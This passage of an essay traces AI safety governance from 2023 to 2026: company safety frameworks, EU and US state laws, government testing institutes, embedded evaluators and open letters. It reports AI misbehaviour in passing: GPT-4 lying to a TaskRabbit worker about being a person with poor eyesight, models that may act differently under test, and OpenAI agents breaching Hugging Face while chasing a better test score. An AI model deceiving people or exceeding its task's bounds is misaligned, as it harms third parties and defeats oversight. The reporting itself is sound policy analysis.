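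The promise to pause had spread from one company to 16, but each chose its own threshold, and nobody could punish a company that broke its promise. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to CSIS, but Williams and Freund count only 12 that had adopted such a framework by March 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Quality was also a problem. CSIS cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI, which gave the best company 34% for risk management, and a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Both organizations want stricter rules, so they may mark harshly, but that is unlikely to fully explain such poor results.

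In Europe, the safety framework gained legal weight. The AI Act doesn't specify how developers should meet its duties on systemic risk, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs. The chapter's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website on the Act.

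The code keeps more of the 2023 idea than any American law does. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

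On 1 August 2025 the Commission recognised the code as a way to comply with the Act (MLex, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta still has to obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

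Influence now runs in both directions. In August 2025, METR released a template, drawn mainly from the European code, that any company can use to write a safety framework (METR, 2025).

### What the American states kept

Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that independent experts evaluate models, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

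In July Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to cover these subjects. He included a duty to hire outside evaluators, but the legislature removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect in January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

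New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Early versions required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and prohibited developers from releasing models that were too dangerous. None of these provisions remained in the final text that Governor Kathy Hochul settled in December. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once a mild version became law in the state where most of the companies are based, legislators elsewhere moved towards it.

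Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. It resembles the California law but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. It also gives auditors legal duties, with possible penalties for neglecting them. CSIS worries that this could deter small research groups, which do much of the independent testing today.

| Step | Capability trigger | Promise to pause | Publication | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Penalty |
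|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Company defines levels | Yes | Yes | Process for disclosing vulnerabilities at ASL-3 | No general duty | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Company sets thresholds | "In the extreme" | Yes | Not required | Optional | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Company sets risk tiers | Proceeds only if it judges risk acceptable | Summary where needed | Within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
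| California report, 2025 | Left open | No | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | None (advice only) |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Company sets thresholds | No | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Must disclose whether used | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Company sets thresholds | Ban on dangerous releases dropped | Yes | 72 hours | Must disclose whether used | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
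| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Company sets thresholds | No | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Yearly from 2028 | Yes, including for auditors |

Every binding text still includes the capability trigger, but the trigger is weaker than it was in the 2023 policy. Under that policy, a result showing a dangerous capability led to a stated consequence, which might be a pause. Under the state laws, the company chooses both the threshold and the consequence, and the state checks whether the company followed its own rules.

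This may discourage ambitious promises. A developer that includes a pause in its legal framework risks a fine if it later carries on, and it can avoid that risk by leaving the pause out. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it meets legal requirements through separate documents to keep the voluntary policy focused on the worst risks. This explanation is reasonable, and there is no evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid liability, but separating the documents does help it do so.

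The American fines are also small. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for a single violation.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which removed the pledge to pause. The company promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. Stronger measures, such as enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

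Its main argument was that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic had made a similar argument for building such models in the first place.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described problems with the tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people, and politicians had turned against regulation. Some protections might also be impossible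 for one company to achieve alone. RAND had concluded that its highest security standard was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the old rule also gave companies a strong incentive not to find dangerous capabilities, because finding one would force them to stop.

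Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company had largely given up hard barriers to release and would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. He added that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. The change log records a possible example from May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. The company narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision.

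Williams and Freund also argued that a pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice from the company, and that people will probably be less alarmed by a report in which the company admits to high risk but releases the model anyway. They warned that other developers that copied Anthropic's policy may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. If only regulation can solve the collective problem, they argued, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They also objected that outsiders review the new risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so the company still largely judges itself.

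Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version at Anthropic, had also helped ARC Evals word its 2023 post. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

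METR's original proposal also had an exception, but a company that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception therefore did not betray the original idea. The critics have a stronger case when they complain about the impression it gave. Many people understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive about version 3.0, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

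In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company could evidently still restrain itself without the old pledge. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced Anthropic to limit access, and that another company might have released the model.

### Unfinished bills and a voluntary accord

Much of the newer legislation deals with who should check the companies' work, a question that California and New York left open. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Whether either bill became law is unconfirmed. Their two-year session ended on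 31 August 2026, so any bill that had not passed by then would have to start again. Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted laws on independent verification organisations, the idea behind SB 813.

The same model appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would make the main duties in the state laws federal and, in return, block state laws on AI development for three years. In *The Flood*, a July commentary, Leicht argued that the gains for safety were real and that safety groups should have considered the bargain seriously. The most prominent groups rejected it because of the block on state laws, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thought the draft would probably have failed anyway.

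On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord provides for the outside check that California and New York had dropped, but it imposes no legal duty or penalty, so it is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the Illinois law.

As of 4 December the accord was still voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and members of Congress had not agreed on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Circulating drafts would require continuous independent evaluation and incident reports. Some legislators also want companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, a provision that state legislators dropped after SB 1047. Democrats take control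 of Congress in January, and bills from the current Congress will lapse.

### Research or company practice?

Anthropic claims that frameworks like its own helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. Williams and Freund also call the frameworks a foundation for these laws, and Mowshowitz agrees about the two American ones. None of these sources is neutral, since Anthropic wants its policy to have mattered and the others belong to the network or write for its members. But their claim fits the dates. Before September 2023, no company had published a document that linked tests for catastrophic capabilities to particular protections, and within just over two years three governments had adopted this unusual kind of document. General concern about ChatGPT could explain why a government would pass a law on AI safety, but not why all three chose the same kind of document.

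CSIS offers a less flattering account, in which legislatures mostly wrote existing practice into law. It compared six state bills with the European code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators in 2025. The most demanding bills failed, while the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The leading developers had already published frameworks by the time Newsom signed SB 53, so that part of the law required little new from them.

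The states dropped nearly every provision that would have let someone other than the company stop a model, which supports CSIS's view. The promise to pause was central to the researchers' proposal, so it should have survived if their arguments had been enough. Requirements for outside audits would have burdened companies less than a pause, and the California report had recommended independent evaluation, but they still failed in two of the three states.

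Copying explains only part of these rules. The Seoul commitments contained no deadlines for reporting incidents, and no voluntary policy could impose a fine. Illinois adopted an audit requirement that companies had defeated in California and New York, and the European code went far enough that Meta rejected it. Legislators also had models outside the network, such as data breach rules, where the 72-hour deadline is common.

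The most likely history combines the two accounts. Researchers devised the framework, Anthropic showed that a company could operate with one, and competitors adopted versions they found acceptable. Legislators then required the parts that these versions had in common, which gave companies a strong influence over how much of the research became law. A state might have passed some transparency law without ARC Evals, but that law would probably have required a different document.

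Even a law that copies existing practice makes that practice harder to abandon. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. But if it stopped publishing a safety framework, it would now break California law.

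## From research groups to government institutes: testing for dangerous capabilities

A safety framework depends on tests that can find a dangerous ability before it does harm. At the start of 2023, no government had a team that could run such tests on a leading AI model. By the end of that year, Britain had created an institute to run them, and other countries soon copied it. Researchers in the AI safety network had developed the tests and proposed that governments run them, but British ministers also had their own reasons to agree.

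### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a weapon. Testers start with a harmful act and ask experts which steps are hard. They turn those steps into tasks, such as finding a flaw in a simulated company network, and measure how well skilled people or older models do on them. Then they give the model tools, good instructions and many attempts to try to get its best performance. The developer often switches off the safeguards that make the model refuse, because a determined criminal might get around them.

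A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 3% or higher with the same confidence takes about 100 straight failures. Even then, the testers may have missed the instructions that would have worked.

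ARC Evals, the group now called METR, ran the first widely known test of this kind on an early version of GPT-4, and OpenAI published the outcome in March 2023. The researchers tested whether the model could keep running without human help by copying itself to new servers and acquiring money. They concluded that it couldn't, though it completed some of the steps. In one exercise, it needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out software. Through a researcher who relayed its messages, it requested help from a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked if he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.

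The story spread more widely than the caveats. ARC Evals had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune it (train it further on particular tasks). The group wrote that it would need to do both to judge the released model reliably.

Two months later Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors turned the practice into a policy proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyberattacks, deception and self-copying, and also wanted tests of whether a model is inclined to use them. Developers would use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Two of the co-authors, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, had already proposed in 2021 that governments measure what AI systems can do themselves, so that officials would not depend on companies for the information.

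Some members of the network thought these tests were the wrong basis for policy. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper originally addressed to the Bletchley summit, objected that under them a model counts as safe until someone shows it to be dangerous, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe. Testers would also need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has, because people keep discovering new abilities in models that millions have already used. Supporters of testing could reply that nobody knows how to prove a general model safe either, so requiring proof would in effect ban the largest models. Miotti would accept that, since he also wanted a worldwide cap on training compute at 10^24 operations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous the next models are likely to be.

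Researchers have also struggled to develop tests that keep up with the models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Britain in 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) is the fullest account of the British case. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung was another of Shevlane's co-authors, so they are describing a policy that people close to them wanted. But their dates and quotations are easy to check, and they discuss other causes at length.

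OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. His government's white paper of March 2023 still left AI to existing regulators, and ministers wrote that specific rules for large models would be "premature". That spring they also announced a £100 million taskforce on such models, but mainly to give Britain its own capabilities and get businesses to use them.

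Pressure grew quickly from March, when the investor Ian Hogarth signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. He published an essay on "God-like AI" in April. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the risk to human existence was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. By the end of the month all three had signed a public statement on the danger of extinction.

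Sunak announced the summit in June and appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Its focus shifted from promoting British AI to studying the dangers of AI, and the three companies promised it early or priority access to their models. According to Hogarth, his department then employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Within a few months the taskforce had an advisory board that included senior intelligence officials as well as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, two more of Shevlane's co-authors. It worked with ARC Evals, Apollo Research and the British AI company Faculty. It was also renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* had defined "frontier AI" in July, although the leading companies were also using the term by then.

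The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, had led the preparations. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought a declaration without China would mean far less. The 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union, agreed that frontier models pose particular risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test models together. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

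More radical campaigners got much less than they had asked for. Miotti had said before the summit that an "adequate" outcome would be for governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI models. The governments at Bletchley did not agree to any limit.

### Brexit and an older idea

British governments had been looking for a leading role in AI since the vote to leave the European Union. In 2021 the technology secretary called Brexit a "fresh opportunity" to set the global path for digital regulation, and his successor made a similar argument in the 2023 white paper. Britain could not match America or China in building models and no longer had a vote on European law, but it could still host a summit and run a respected laboratory.

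In April 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI had already suggested that Britain hold a summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The committee had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane".

The network therefore can't claim the idea of a summit, but it has a better claim to the summit's focus on catastrophic risk. A wish for influence after Brexit explains why Britain wanted to host, but a meeting about biased software or data protection, which is roughly what the Lords had in mind, would have satisfied that wish just as well. The turn to catastrophic risk came between March and June 2023, when the lab chiefs spoke to Sunak, and Hogarth arrived. The researchers who advised the taskforce had already written down which tests they wanted. Because their proposal came before the decision and we know who carried it,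 the network's influence here is at least as well documented as RAND's part in the American compute threshold.

Britain might have set up a testing institute without the research groups. In June 2023 Tony Blair's institute proposed a national laboratory for AI safety, and ministers had already set aside the £100 million. But under a different chair, a taskforce on "sovereign capabilities" could easily have spent that money on computers for British start-ups.

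The lab chiefs make it harder to assign credit, because their companies grew partly out of the network but they also had a commercial reason to prefer a government that tested models to one that regulated them. Sunak gave them testing without regulation. Days before the summit, he said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

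### How the institute works

The institute needed people who had worked with leading models, and few of them were in government, so it recruited heavily from the companies it would examine and the non-profits around them. Jade Leung, another of Shevlane's co-authors, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became the chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clark of Anthropic said the institute moved as fast as a start-up and began large tests as soon as it had access, though he admitted he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong. He had been proposing such a body since 2021 and was likely to approve of it, but he also knew the work from a developer's side.

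The institutes' access to models has always depended on the companies. In April 2024 Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the British institute test its next models before release, despite the promises of the previous year. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, in three areas of possible misuse, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They found it mostly comparable to earlier models, though only o1 could solve some of the cryptography problems. OpenAI describes the arrangement as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

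By 2026 the results were more alarming. In April the British institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A few weeks later, the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable in its cyber tests. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-protected company. The institute could inform, but not control, how the companies released these models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, while OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on general sale.

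### The American institute and the international report

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, so Shevlane's co-authors now held senior technical posts in both countries. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute that August.

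Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February and focused it more on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The testing continued, and that summer CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within a day of learning of them. The administration distrusted the network but still wanted the testing, perhaps because a test for hacking ability is useful to a government whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

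Other countries set up institutes too. In November 2024, an international network of ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, held its first meeting. The members share methods and run joint tests, which is cheaper for the smaller ones than building everything themselves. The British institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which companies and researchers use.

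Governments at Bletchley had also asked for a regular scientific review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries advises him. He presented a draft at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies promised to write safety frameworks. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, and makes no policy recommendations. It is useful to the network because officials can cite it instead of a campaign group. Its contributors include people who doubt the larger dangers, and it sets out their disagreements, so the network doesn't control its contents.

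### Outside evaluators move into the labs

Institutes and non-profits usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The July attack supports Apollo's conclusion, although Apollo had a direct interest in it because it wanted to do the embedded evaluations itself.

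In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

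Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can black out narrowly defined passages, and METR can publicly object when it does. OpenAI named four groups a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

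| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff; free to publish, with redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
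| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot; will publish |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Critics objected most to OpenAI's version. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired,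 called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the groups were well chosen and the investigations valuable, but agreed that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged. He noticed that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment.

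Independence is a problem at both companies because each chooses its own examiners. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work. Non-profits can avoid taking payment from the companies they examine by using donors' money, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR and Apollo come from the same small circle as many of the people whose work they examine.

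An earlier METR project, a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, gives some idea of what deep access can produce. Anthropic commissioned the study before the September pledge, and METR published it in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also reviewed the company's August risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that a company assessing itself would have had little reason to publish.

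However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Helping competitors go faster is a real safety concern, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

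A law could settle who gets access and what they may publish. The European Union and Illinois have laws that do part of this. Britain still had no frontier AI law at the end of 2026, and its institute could test only what the companies chose to show it. In opposition, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had attacked Sunak for failing to impose binding rules on the companies, and the party's 2024 manifesto promised rules for the handful that build the most powerful models. Kyle then became the minister responsible but did not introduce them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing American investment.

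## Public warnings, meetings with legislators and election money

A fellow in a Senate office or a researcher with a draft for the White House needs an official who is already willing to listen. Members of the AI safety network who have no such official take a slower route. They warn the public, use the attention to get meetings with legislators, and ask them for a bill. Any of these steps can fail. Public attention may fade within a week, and a legislator who agrees may have no power to pass anything. Donors on both sides also spend money to change who gets elected. In 2026 American campaigners got further this way than before, though Congress had passed none of the main bills by early December.

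### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face.

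| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Over 30,000 people in the end, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 1,134 employees of leading AI companies on the first day |
| Request | A six-month pause | That the world treat the risk as a priority | American support for building the tools to slow AI development |
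| What followed | No pause | Wide publicity, but it proposed no policy to adopt | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no binding federal rule by December |

Labs went on to train much stronger models, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, but some politicians reacted to the pause letter. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of its concerns and called for a world summit on AI. The extinction statement came out before the summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, but Sunak had already met the three lab chiefs by then, so the statement can't have started their conversation about the danger.

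Campaigners then sought signatures from other groups. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to let staff criticise them openly about risks. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on the call in its own AI Safety Newsletter.

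Fewer people signed the 2026 letter, but they were people who build the systems. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

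Their request was milder than the one from 2023. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they said competition kept any one lab from slowing down alone.

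Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Altman, who had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The organisers of the pause letter had addressed the labs from outside. In 2026 the largest lab was involved, so officials could hardly dismiss the text as the work of people who don't understand the technology. The drawback is that OpenAI helped decide what its own worried employees would ask for.

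### Briefing legislators

A letter gives politicians a reason to accept meetings, and ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, systematically requests them in Britain. In May 2025 staff member Leticia García wrote on LessWrong that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians in about half a year. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

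The number of briefings comes from ControlAI itself, but the supporters are public, so anyone can check them. Their support has not led to a law. Britain's government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons, and ministers had already put off the rules that Labour promised in 2024. A hundred supporters spread over several chambers can't easily force a bill through, though they can embarrass a minister.

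In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill, although few bills pass. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superhuman AI, with him. Soares told New York magazine that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In the autumn of 2026, he planned to meet one representative, but about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

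Mowshowitz, who quotes this interview in his newsletter, adds that the book convinced Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI could threaten human existence. Both men want the warnings to succeed, and six members are a small part of a House of 435. Neither man connects the meeting to a particular bill. The meeting is better evidence that attention helps people get meetings with legislators than that those people change the law.

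### The attack on Hugging Face as a policy window

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while trying to score better on a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had caused it. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.

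The act would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that the homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied an emergency order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

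The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. At that point Hugging Face had not yet told the public about the breach, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The bill looks like a reaction to the attack because Lieu cited the attack when he introduced it on 23 July. (The headline wrongly puts the introduction before the breach.)

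The bill's text also doesn't match the attack well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A bill written in response to the Hugging Face attack would probably have covered it.

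The idea goes back at least to California's SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its sponsors included the youth-led advocacy group Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Lieu's bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million to train, the same cost threshold as in SB 1047, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 uses the same revenue figure but applies it to the developer as a whole.

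A drafter could have chosen these round numbers independently. Lieu had also co-chaired the House's AI task force and had his own record on the subject. The network proposed the shutdown duty first, but no public document shows who advised Lieu or how the idea got from Sacramento to his office. The incident explains why a bill with two sponsors made national news.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, which they had published in June. After the election, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

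Critics thought Congress was overreacting. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the agents had been told to find vulnerabilities and had found them. He doubted a government could order a shutdown quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His point about speed is strong for an attack that ends in hours, but weaker for a model that keeps misbehaving for weeks.

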